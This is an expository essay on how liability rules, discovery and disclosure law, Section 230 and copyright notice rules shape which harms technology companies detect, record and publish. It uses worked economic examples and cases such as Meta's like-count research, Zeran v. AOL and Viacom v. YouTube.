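# How legal liability shapes which harms companies measure

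## What liability law asks a company to know

Legal liability is the obligation to pay, or otherwise answer, for a harm. Most writing about it concerns care, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Liability also affects what a company knows. Someone has to notice a harm before anyone can prevent it, and that person's notes may later be shown to a jury. A *liability regime*, the set of rules that determines when a company must pay and what the other side must prove, can therefore give a company more or less reason to look for harms.

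Suppose some staff at a photo-sharing service suspect that showing how many likes each post receives makes certain teenagers feel worse. The company must choose whether to run a study to *detect* the harm, whether to *record* the result in writing or only discuss it, and whether to *disclose* it to users, regulators or researchers. These choices are separate in practice, so a company may test a great deal and publish nothing, or publish long reports on the harms it finds easiest to count.

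Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran an experiment on like counts called Project Daisy in January 2020, after research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive, but the project still became an issue in litigation by state attorneys general, who alleged that the company had estimated that hiding like counts would cost it 1 percent of its advertising revenue and had then declined to hide them by default.

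### Who can bring a claim, and what they must prove

An injured user of the photo service could sue it for damages, and so could an institution that bore some of the cost. In August 2026, individuals and school districts had thousands of suits under way against Meta, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Public authorities can also sue, often for penalties or court orders. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta under the state's consumer-protection statute, and a jury found 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each, totaling $375 million, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Some regulators, including the European Commission, can impose fines without first going to court.

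The ordinary private claim falls under tort, the law of wrongful injury. A common form is *negligence*, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver hits someone while looking at a phone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury of a kind the law recognises. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

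Suppose the photo service ran its study and found that hiding the counts improved girls' mood. A claimant would use the result to show that the company could foresee her injury and that leaving the counts on was careless. If managers read the study and did nothing, she might also ask for punitive damages, which courts reserve for particularly egregious behaviour. The study would help her less in proving what caused her own illness. An average effect across thousands of users does not establish that like counts made this one girl depressed, and in New Mexico both parties presented evidence that genes, family, neighbourhood and much else shape mental health. If the study found no effect, the company would use it as evidence in its defence.

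### How much turns on knowledge

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. The rule applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, but in a negligence case it must also work out how much care the company took and how much it should have taken, so the company's files matter far more.

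Shavell gives the standard economic account of strict liability and negligence. A firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability the firm bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so it chooses that level. Under negligence the firm pays *h* only if its care falls below the court's standard, and if the court has set the standard at the best level, the firm will meet it. If a $100,000 redesign cuts the chance of a $10 million injury from 5 percent to 2 percent, it saves $300,000 in expected harm, so the firm should build it under either rule. But the firm can do this calculation only if it knows both probabilities. Shavell mentions ignorance of the right level of care as one reason why injurers take too little of it. Whether it pays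 a firm to learn the right level is a separate problem in the theory.

*Product liability*, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products, is hard to classify as either strict liability or negligence. The Congressional Research Service presents it as a prominent example of strict liability, since a person injured by a defective product does not have to show that the seller was careless. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a mix of standards, some strict and some closer to negligence, in proportions that vary by state.

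Other rules set a *knowledge standard*, under which a company is liable only if it knew of the harm (actual knowledge) or should have known of it (constructive knowledge). A web host whose staff have read a complaint about a forged nude photograph has actual knowledge. If the staff leave a year of such complaints unread, a court may decide that the host should have known.

*Immunity* applies regardless of what the company knew. When a user sues an American social network over another user's defamatory post, the network will generally defeat the claim even if its staff had read the post. The protection covers material from third parties, so New Mexico deliberately sued Meta over its own conduct in designing its products rather than as a publisher, according to the state's Department of Justice. A *safe harbour* protects a company only if it meets certain conditions. A video site can keep its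 protection from copyright damages if, among other things, it promptly takes down a pirated film once the owner gives notice.

### How an internal document becomes evidence

Claimants rarely know at the outset what a company's researchers found. In the United States they learn it through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* allows discovery of any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. This includes slide decks, chat messages and abandoned drafts. The New Mexico court's findings cite internal Meta presentations and an employee's chat message by exhibit number. Courts in continental Europe generally order much less disclosure, so an internal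 study is a bigger legal risk in California than in Germany.

The main exception is *legal privilege*, the right to withhold communications with lawyers and work prepared for litigation. If the photo service's lawyers commission an analysis because a family has threatened to sue, the company can usually withhold it, but a product team's routine study of like counts is not protected. The other side can still obtain work prepared for litigation by showing a substantial need for it and no practical way to get the equivalent elsewhere, though the court must protect the lawyers' own opinions and theories. A company that withholds a document must also describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim of privilege.

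Under a separate rule on deletion, a court can order measures to cure the damage to the other side if a company should have preserved electronic records for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so and lost them permanently. The court may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if it finds that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) points out that this rule does not create the duty to preserve records, which comes from judge-made law and begins when a lawsuit is expected. A company is therefore freest to choose whether to record a harm early on, when the harm is only suspected and nobody has complained. Discovery also covers only records that exist, so a claimant can demand a study the company ran but has no claim against it in discovery for failing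 to run one.

Documents that a company hands over in a lawsuit do not automatically become public. A judge can seal trade secrets, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. A good deal of what companies know about their products has probably reached opposing lawyers but not the public.

### Where the pressure to measure comes from

Private lawsuits put indirect pressure on a company to measure. No claimant can order the photo service to study like counts in advance. The company does so if it expects the results to prevent injuries or help its defence, but it must also consider how a claimant could use them. Industry practice also adds pressure. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that skips a test all its competitors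 run takes a legal risk.

Regulators can impose a *risk assessment duty*, which requires a company to look for specified kinds of harm before anyone has sued or complained. Courts sometimes impose something similar afterwards. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*, the consent judgment that a federal judge entered against Meta on 26 August 2026 provides for an independent auditor and a decade of obligations.

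Disclosure rules govern what a company tells people. Some require it to publish particular figures, and others, including consumer-protection and securities law, penalise it for misleading customers or investors. The New Mexico penalty was for misleading people. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away had they been informed, so nobody had to prove 75,000 injuries. A rule against misleading people most affects a company that has already found a problem, unless another rule requires the company to investigate.

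### Which harm, as well as how much

Large platforms have mostly counted breaches of their own rules, and the simplest such figure is the number of items removed. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That figure measures the company's enforcement work, so it does not show how many scams stayed up or how much money people lost. Such counts also change with the company's own policy, so a fall in them is not good evidence that users are behaving better. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that the number of Facebook posts Meta acted on as hateful fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018, after Meta gave up proactive enforcement of all but its most serious rules.

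Meta prefers a *prevalence metric*, an estimate of how often users see content that breaks the company's rules. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) describes the method. Staff sample content views and label how many show violating content. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one, and the company compares the result to the concentration of a pollutant in air. This improves on counting removals because it includes violations that moderators missed, but the estimate still depends on how reviewers label the sample. On Instagram, measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changed review procedures.

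A *harm survey* asks users what harmful experiences they have had, whether or not any rule was broken. Its results can differ widely from measures based on content views, as figures for bullying on Instagram show. For July to September 2021, Meta put bullying and harassment at five to six of every 10,000 views, Harris reported in *Facebook Lifts The Lid On More Data Amid Pressure For Greater Transparency*. That October, Arturo Bejar, a consultant to Instagram, wrote to Meta's executives about an internal survey. In its initial results, as many as 21.8 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had been the target of bullying in the previous seven days, according to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023).

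Both numbers can be right, because one is a share of views and the other is a share of people over a week. At that prevalence, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week (an illustrative figure) would see a violating one about every two weeks. If exposure were random, roughly four in ten such users would see at least one in any given week. The two measures also differ in what they count as bullying. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* acknowledges that its bullying metric covers only cases that a reviewer can judge without deeper context. A remark that looks harmless to a stranger may be cruel to the one pupil who gets the reference. Bejar recalls from earlier work at Facebook that in half of the cases teenagers flagged as most intense, the content looked benign to outside observers.

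A company that relies on user reports will miss most bad experiences. By Bejar's figures, 51 percent of users surveyed had a bad experience within a week. Of those, 1 percent reported the content, and 2 percent of the people who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, that is 5,100 who had a bad experience, 51 who reported the content and about one who got it removed.

Survey answers depend on memory and on how the question is worded, and Meta's researchers later lowered one figure in the same survey, for unwanted sexual advances towards 13-to-15-year-olds, from 24.4 to 13 percent. Bejar is also an advocate who wants the law to make platforms publish such surveys. But outsiders can run them too. The University of Southern California's Neely Center surveys a nationally representative American panel, and Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports results through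 January 2025. A survey seems better for measuring whether people are getting hurt, and prevalence for measuring whether moderators are enforcing the rules.

A legal duty to publish does not guarantee that a company will publish the more informative number. In a transparency report on Instagram under EU law, Meta (2025) lists 20 orders from member states' authorities concerning bullying and harassment. That count is nearly useless for estimating how many Europeans had been bullied.

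### The regimes

Five bodies of law most affect what technology companies look for, write down and publish. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives *intermediaries*, the companies that host or pass on material made by others, immunity from most claims over that material. Notice rules in US copyright law and EU hosting law protect a host only if it acts once it learns of unlawful material. US law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of. The EU Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce certain risks their services create. Product liability covers defective design and missing warnings as well as manufacturing faults. Developers of AI models fall partly under several of these regimes, and under newer statutes written for them.

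## When it pays a company to find out

A firm usually has to spend money to find out how likely its product is to hurt someone. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines whether the prospect of paying damages gives the firm enough reason to do so.

In a simple example, a manufacturer has a new product with a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. A dangerous product will cause harm of 100 (the unit does not matter) and a safe one none. A fix costs 10 and removes the harm. A test costs 3 and shows for certain whether the product is dangerous.

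We also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its expected cost, which is the average cost across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) gives the example of a person who treats a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000 the same as a certain bill of $10,000.

If the manufacturer does nothing, expected harm is 20. If it fixes the product without testing, it spends 10. If it tests first, it spends 3, plus 10 in the one case in five where the product needs fixing, for an expected total of 5. Testing is therefore cheapest for society, and would be at any price below 8, because four times in five it avoids an unnecessary fix.

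### How the liability rule changes the choice

Under strict liability the manufacturer's own costs match society's, so it tests. Shavell proved more generally that a strictly liable firm gathers the right amount of information about risk and then takes the right amount of care, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) explain in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Kaplow and Shavell reached the same result in a paper published the same year as Shavell's. Neither proof includes insurance.

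Negligence is more complicated because the result depends on what a court counts as reasonable care. If reasonable care includes testing, a firm that skips the test must pay for any harm that follows. The firm therefore faces the same costs of 5, 10 and 20 as under strict liability, so it tests.

If the court considers only whether the firm acted sensibly on what it knew, the firm still tests when the chance of danger is 0.2. Without testing, it would be expected to spend 10 on a fix to avoid expected harm of 20, and testing first is cheaper. If the chance of danger is only 0.05, expected harm falls to 5, so a firm that hasn't tested can reasonably decline to spend 10 on a fix, and it owes nothing if the product turns out to be dangerous. The firm then has no reason to test, even though testing would reduce the expected cost to society from 5 to 3.5. A rule that judges a firm by what it knew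 can therefore fail to encourage testing for dangers that seem unlikely at the outset.

Shavell compared several versions of the negligence rule and concluded that whether firms learn the right amount depends on the details of the rule. Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even make firms investigate too much. A firm that meets the standard does not pay for the remaining harm, so learning how to meet the standard can be worth more to the firm than to society.

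The incentive disappears if the firm is liable only for dangers it actually knows about. It then pays nothing if it does not test, but expects to pay 5 if it does, for the test and, if the result is bad, the fix. So it does not test, and its customers bear expected harm of 20. A constructive-knowledge rule restores part of the incentive. If the firm thinks there is a one in ten chance that a court will say it should have known of the danger, it expects to pay 2 if it does not test, which is still less than 5. It tests only if that chance exceeds one in four.

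A duty to test also works only if a court can tell whether the firm fulfilled it. Shavell points out that courts cannot include a precaution in the standard of care if they cannot observe it, so firms will take that precaution properly under strict liability but not under negligence. A court can probably establish whether a toy maker ran the usual test for lead paint, but it would find it harder to decide whether a photo-sharing service should have thought to study its like counts.

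### When victims need the firm's records

The example so far assumes that every injured customer with a valid claim wins. In practice, a customer may be unable to prove that the product was dangerous or that it injured her. Suppose the firm is strictly liable, but victims win only with probability *p* without its records. Assume also that if the firm has tested and found a danger, its records always prove the claim. Under EU rules, courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, which makes this assumption more realistic.

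A firm that tests still expects to pay 5. If the result is bad, it will spend 10 on the fix rather than keep a document that would cost it 100 in court. A firm that does not test can either fix the product anyway for 10 or leave it alone and pay expected damages of 0.2 × *p* × 100 = 20*p*. It will choose the cheaper option. Testing therefore saves the firm money only if 20*p* exceeds 5, which means *p* must be above 0.25.

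For a phone battery that catches fire, *p* is probably well above that level, since the owner has the burnt phone as evidence. It may be far lower for a social media feature such as like counts, whose effect on any one teenager is hard to prove.

The example so far assumes that a fix removes all the harm. Suppose instead that a dangerous product still causes harm of 20 after the fix, and that victims can prove it using the firm's test records. A firm that tests now expects to pay 3 for the test plus 0.2 × (10 + 20) for the fix and the damages, or 9 in all. Leaving an untested product alone still costs 20*p*, so the threshold rises to 0.45.

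The table sets out the firm's expected costs under each of these arrangements. In each row the firm chooses the lowest figure.

| Arrangement | Test, and fix if dangerous | Fix without testing | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every valid claim succeeds | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Negligence with a duty to test | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Liability only for known dangers | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Strict liability, *p* = 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
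| Strict liability, *p* = 0.2, residual harm of 20 | 9 | 10.8 | 4 |

The last row is the most troubling. Testing and fixing would cut expected harm from 20 to 4, but the firm would pay 4 in expected damages either way, because victims can prove one claim in five without the test and all of them with it. The firm would spend 5 on the test and the fix without reducing the damages it expects to pay.

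### Policing the firm's own staff

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, found much the same problem in how firms police their own employees. They studied the rule that makes a company strictly liable for crimes and other wrongs its staff commit at work. The rule gives a company good reason to prevent misconduct, for instance by tightening security at a drug warehouse so that nobody can steal painkillers. It gives the company less reason to monitor and investigate, because doing so makes misconduct more likely to come to light.

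Monitoring deters some employees from misconduct, which lowers the company's expected liability. But it also helps the government catch and punish the misconduct that still occurs, since prosecutors can subpoena the company's records. Arlen and Kraakman call these the deterrent effect and the liability enhancement effect. They cite the case of Princeton Newport, a securities firm, where the government obtained evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the firm's documents and taped phone calls.

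In one numerical example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the government detects each offence with probability 1/5. If the fine is *F* for each offence, the company expects to pay *F*. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay 1.5*F* plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine widens this gap, so no fine will make the company monitor.

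The product example has the same feature. When injurers sometimes escape liability, economists usually propose raising damages in proportion. If a firm pays for only one harm in five, Shavell would multiply the damages by five. This works when the fix removes all the harm, because the untested firm's expected damages rise from 4 to 20 while the tested firm pays none. But if the fix leaves residual harm of 20, the remedy fails, because expected damages are 20 whether or not the firm tests, and testing and fixing cost another 5. The cheapest option for the firm is to fix the product without testing, at an expected cost of 14, even though testing first would have cost society only 9.

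Arlen and Kraakman would make liability depend partly on whether the company monitored. If a company expects no fine when it monitors properly, and a fine of twice the cost of monitoring when it doesn't monitor, it will monitor. The weakness of such a rule is that a court has to know what proper monitoring looks like, though they think even a poorly specified duty will induce some monitoring. A company that escapes all liability by monitoring also has too little reason to cut back a harmful line of business. They therefore prefer a composite regime, with heavy penalties that the law reduces, but does not remove, for companies that monitor and report.

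American law has moved some way in this direction. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have offered companies lower penalties for meeting certain compliance duties. According to Arlen (2022), US enforcement policy now combines broad corporate liability with rewards for companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate fully.

Some US states instead gave companies a legal privilege for environmental audit reports. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that these privileges did not give companies proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report. The product example suggests one reason. If the firm could withhold its test records in the residual-harm case, victims of the fixed product would again succeed only with probability *p*, and the threshold for testing would fall from 0.45 to about 0.31. At *p* = 0.2 the firm would still not test, because victims would usually lose their claims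 anyway.

Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about intentional wrongdoing, although they say their basic conclusions also apply to accidents in activities governed by strict liability. A company that studies how its product affects teenagers creates the same kind of record as one that polices its staff.

### A penalty for not testing

When *p* is 0.2 and the fix removes all the harm, doing nothing costs the firm 4 and testing costs it 5, so it saves 1 by not testing. An expected penalty above 1 for failing to test would change its decision. If a regulator catches one in ten firms that don't test, the fine has to exceed 10. With residual harm of 20, the firm saves 5 by not testing, so the fine would have to exceed 50.

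Shavell argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Liability is too weak when victims may not sue or the injurer cannot pay in full, and regulation is less effective because the regulator does not know enough about the risk.

A regulator that requires a test has to specify it, so the regulator's ignorance matters a good deal. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, mention how narrow the required tests can be. US rules made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic. A firm can comply fully with rules like these and still not know about a danger the regulator did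 not think of.

### Having to publish the result

A firm may also hesitate to test if it would have to tell its customers what it found. Polinsky and Shavell show that firms acquire more information about product risk when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory.

Suppose that a product has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous, that nobody can fix it, and that buyers would pay 60 if they knew it was safe. Firms are not liable for harm, but they must disclose their test results. An untested firm can charge 40, because buyers subtract the expected harm of 20. A firm that tests can charge 60 if the result is good and sells nothing if it is bad, so its expected revenue is 0.8 × 60 = 48. The test is worth 8 to the firm.

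If disclosure is voluntary, the 40 firms with good results publish them. The ten with bad results say nothing, and buyers cannot distinguish them from the 50 that never tested. Of these 60 silent firms, 20 sell dangerous products, so buyers subtract about 33 and pay about 27. A firm that tests now expects to receive about 53, compared with about 27 for one that does not. The value of the test rises from 8 to about 27. Part of the increase comes from being able to hide a bad result, and the rest from buyers' suspicion of silent firms.

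Firms in this market can stay silent about their test results only because some firms really have none. If buyers knew that every firm had tested, the safest of the silent firms would gain by publishing its results, then the next safest, until hardly any firm could stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Polinsky and Shavell explain that firms with bad results avoid it because buyers can't tell them apart from firms that have no results.

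More testing is not always better, however. In the example, the dangerous products still sell, so the public gains nothing from the tests. Polinsky and Shavell's case for voluntary disclosure depends on buyers valuing the product differently, because good test results then persuade some people to buy a safe product they would otherwise have avoided. They show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition for telling which. In the model in Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and it is better to require sellers to disclose.

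Polinsky and Shavell's result also holds under negligence. Firms take due care and so pay no damages, leaving buyers to bear any remaining harm, so buyers still care about the risk. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because buyers expect full compensation and have no reason to care how dangerous the product is. That conclusion probably does not hold for harms that are hard to prove, since buyers who recover damages only, say, one time in five bear most of the loss themselves. It also changes if buyers can protect themselves. For example, a strictly liable manufacturer wants patients to know that its drug is safer when taken with food.

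### Insurance and insolvency

Insurance can give a firm a reason not to test for a risk, even when the test is free. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show this for risk-averse firms, which will pay to avoid uncertainty. A firm that has not tested can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it tests, it learns whether its own risk is high or low, and its costs change accordingly. Testing is therefore a gamble, which economists call *classification risk*.

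In the case with residual harm of 20, if every valid claim succeeds, a firm that skips the test, fixes its product and buys insurance at a fair price pays 10 for the fix and 4 for the premium, a certain total of 14. A firm that tests pays only 3 if the product is safe. If the product is dangerous, it pays 3 for the test, 10 for the fix and 20 for the residual harm, a total of 33. Testing costs less on average, 9, but a small manufacturer that could not survive a bill of 33 might reasonably prefer the certain 14. That risk is unlikely to matter much to a company the size of Meta.

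In earlier work on negligence, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that a company benefits from learning about its risks if insurers cannot tell whether it has investigated them, but that the knowledge may leave it better or worse off if they can.

Insurance also weakens the link between causing harm and paying for it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite evidence that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets. They also cite a study that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay with their own money. Some link remains because insurers commonly renew policies every year and can raise the premium if the policyholder has a bad claims record.

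A firm that could not afford the damages has another reason not to find out whether its product is dangerous. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. If the manufacturer has only 20 to lose, a dangerous product can cost it no more than that, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 4, while testing costs 5. Under strict liability, the test is worthwhile only if the firm has assets above 25 when every claim succeeds, or above 50 when victims win half the time. A start-up whose product could do far more damage than the company is worth may be nearly indifferent to the worst outcomes under any liability rule. Possible remedies include minimum asset requirements and safety regulation.

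### Reputation, punitive damages and leaks

The worked example counts only ordinary damages, but a firm may also lose customers when its product hurts someone. At *p* = 0.2, if a fix removes all the harm, a loss of just over 5 in future profits from a harmful product would be enough to make testing worthwhile. That loss depends on customers connecting the harm to the product. They usually will when a battery explodes, but they may not notice a harm that victims cannot prove in court, so concern for reputation probably encourages testing least where liability is already weak.

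Punitive damages could either discourage or encourage testing. Suppose that, in the residual-harm case, juries added 30 in punitive damages whenever records showed that the firm had known of the danger, even if it had applied the fix. The expected cost of testing would rise from 9 to 15. Fixing the product without testing, at a cost of 14, would then be cheaper even for a firm certain to lose every valid claim. If juries instead reserved punitive damages for firms that had avoided finding out, they would strengthen the incentive to test. Researchers have used mock jurors to study whether juries punish companies for analysing a risk.

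The example also assumes that nobody sues over a safe product, so a clean test result has no value in court. Real companies are sometimes sued over injuries their products did not cause, so a company that is fairly confident its product is safe has more reason to test than the example implies.

Finally, employees may disclose what they know. Arlen and Kraakman note that some US statutes pay people who report corporate wrongdoing, and others make managers personally liable for failing to report certain violations. An employee can leak a bad test result to victims who would never have obtained it through discovery, so running the test is riskier if the fix is imperfect. But an engineer who suspected a danger, asked for a test and was refused can also testify about that. Her testimony raises *p* even for a firm with no test results, so staying ignorant may protect the firm less than its managers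 expect.

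## Platform immunity and notice rules: Section 230, copyright and EU hosting law

Unlike the firms in the product examples, which made the dangerous thing themselves, online services mostly carry material that other people write. In the 1990s, American courts had to decide when a service should be liable for that material. Two New York cases reached opposite results, and the service that lost was the one that had moderated its message boards.

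CompuServe gave its subscribers access to an electronic library that included a newsletter called Rumorville. A competitor sued over statements in the newsletter that it considered defamatory. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for CompuServe in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991). The judge compared CompuServe to a bookshop or public library, which could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements (quoted by Internet Library). CompuServe was unlikely to know because a separate company managed that part of the service, and the Digital Media Law Project notes that CompuServe had no chance to review the newsletter before it went online.

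Prodigy, an online service with at least two million subscribers, marketed itself to families. It published content guidelines, ran software that screened every post for offensive language, and gave its board leaders a tool for deleting messages. When a user of a finance board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge agreed that message boards should generally be treated like bookshops. But he held that Prodigy's policies, technology and staffing had made it a publisher, and a publisher can be liable for a defamatory statement even if it doesn't know about it.

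Prodigy's users posted 60,000 messages a day. Suppose ten of them are defamatory (an invented figure). A board that screens its messages deletes six, wrongly decides two are lawful, and never notices the other two, so four stay online instead of ten. Under the Prodigy ruling, that board is liable for all four, while a board that never screened and had no reason to know about any of the ten is liable for none.

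The judge considered this objection and thought that customers who wanted a family service might pay enough to cover the extra legal risk. That could have been true of Prodigy, but a service whose users would not pay more for moderation had a good reason to stop moderating.

### Section 230, clause by clause

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Congress was concerned rulings like the one against Prodigy had created "a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content".

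Section 230's main protection is in subsection (c)(1). Courts commonly split it into three conditions, which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court applied in its 2026 judgment against Meta. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", a term that covers social networks and message boards. The claim must treat the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of information. That information must come from "another information content provider", meaning someone other than the defendant.

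If a user of the photo-sharing service writes a defamatory caption and the victim sues the service, all three conditions are met and the claim fails. If the service's own staff wrote the caption, the third condition is not met. The second condition is the hardest to apply. A claim that the service should have deleted the caption meets it, because deciding what to delete is part of a publisher's job, but a claim that the app itself is dangerous may not.

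Subsection (c)(2) mainly covers the opposite complaint, from a user whose post the service took down. The official text on GovInfo protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the provider "considers to be" obscene, excessively violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. The protection depends on the provider's own view of the material, and it applies even if the Constitution would protect the speech from the government. A second part of (c)(2) covers giving others the technical means to restrict material, such as a filter for parents.

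On the hypothetical message board, Section 230(c)(1) removes liability for the four defamatory messages that screening left online, and (c)(2) protects the decision to delete the other six. But a board that doesn't screen is not liable for its ten messages either. Section 230 removed the legal risk of screening but added no legal incentive to do it, so how carefully a service screens now depends only on what its users, advertisers and staff want.

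Courts cannot easily use negligence law to reward services for looking for harmful content. The Ninth Circuit explains that Section 230 bars a claim if the underlying legal duty would require a service to monitor third-party content or face liability. A claimant therefore can't argue that a reasonable service would have searched for the post that hurt her. State legislatures have the same difficulty, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law. Exceptions to the statute include federal criminal law, intellectual property law and, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking.

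Section 230 does not require a service to measure anything, including how many complaints it receives, whether anyone reads them or how long it takes to reply. Keeping such figures is unlikely to make it liable for users' posts. This may be one reason American platforms have published so much about prohibited content and so little about the effects of their own features. A prevalence figure for bullying concerns posts that users wrote, whereas a study of like counts concerns the company's own design, which Section 230 protects less reliably. Prohibited posts are also easier to count than effects on mood, which probably explains part of the difference.

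### Zeran and the case against liability on notice

Section 230 does not mention knowledge, so it was unclear at first whether a service kept its protection after someone complained. The leading answer came from the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997).

Six days after the April 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, an unknown person posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The post included the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the advertisement, with instructions to ask for Ken. Zeran ran a business from home and could not change his number. He called AOL the same day, and a representative assured him that the post would come down, but new ones kept appearing. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

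Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher, and that AOL could still be liable as a distributor, like CompuServe, once it knew about the posts. The Fourth Circuit rejected this because it regarded a distributor as one kind of publisher. It also predicted that if notice created liability, services would delete whatever people complained about, lawful or not, because they could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down. The court expected services to stop policing themselves too, because investigating their own boards would turn up more defamatory material and give claimants a stronger case.

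The second prediction describes the same problem that arises when a firm is liable only for dangers it knows about. On the hypothetical message board, a notice rule makes a service that screens liable for the two messages it saw and wrongly left up, while a service that doesn't screen is liable for none. This penalty for screening is half what it was under the Prodigy ruling, and the service can avoid it by deleting anything doubtful, as the court's first prediction describes. A service under a notice rule might therefore delete a lot in response to complaints but do very little searching of its own.

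The court had no evidence for either prediction. AOL won on the pleadings, the written claims and answers that open a lawsuit, before anyone had tested how services behave. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the ruling was wrong on every ground, and that the judges read a broad free-speech purpose into a provision Congress wrote to encourage screening. The Berkeley law review note *Batzel v. Smith/Barrett v. Rosenthal* also argues that courts have generally misread how far the protection extends in defamation cases.

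*Zeran* also lets services ignore complaints from victims, a drawback that the court's predictions leave out. These complaints are probably the easiest way for a service to learn about harm. Zeran telephoned AOL repeatedly to report the posts, and AOL faced no liability however slowly it responded.

### Copyright: a duty to answer but not to search

Congress chose a notice rule for copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (codified in part at 17 U.S.C. 512) gives online services a safe harbour from damages for users' infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes two of the main conditions. A service must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and a service that hosts material must usually also run a notice-and-takedown system for copyright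 owners to report infringing copies.

A host can also lose its protection without receiving a notice. It must act promptly if it actually knows that material is infringing, or if it is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, which lawyers call *red flag* knowledge. However, under the statute, a host does not have to monitor its service or look for infringement to keep its protection.

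*Viacom v. YouTube* tested how much a host could know in general without losing its protection. Viacom, the owner of MTV, sued YouTube in 2007 over tens of thousands of clips. YouTube employees had estimated from surveys of the site that 75 to 80 percent of all streams contained copyrighted material. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York held that such estimates were not enough on their own to remove YouTube's protection, because both actual and red flag knowledge must concern particular infringing clips. The court also said that deliberate blindness to specific infringements could count as knowledge. Some of YouTube's internal messages did discuss particular clips, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider them. The judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled the following year.

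After *Viacom*, a host can estimate its overall rate of infringement fairly safely, but keeping a list of infringing clips is legally risky unless it takes them down. Someone still has to watch individual clips to produce the estimate, and a careful host would remove the infringing ones in its sample.

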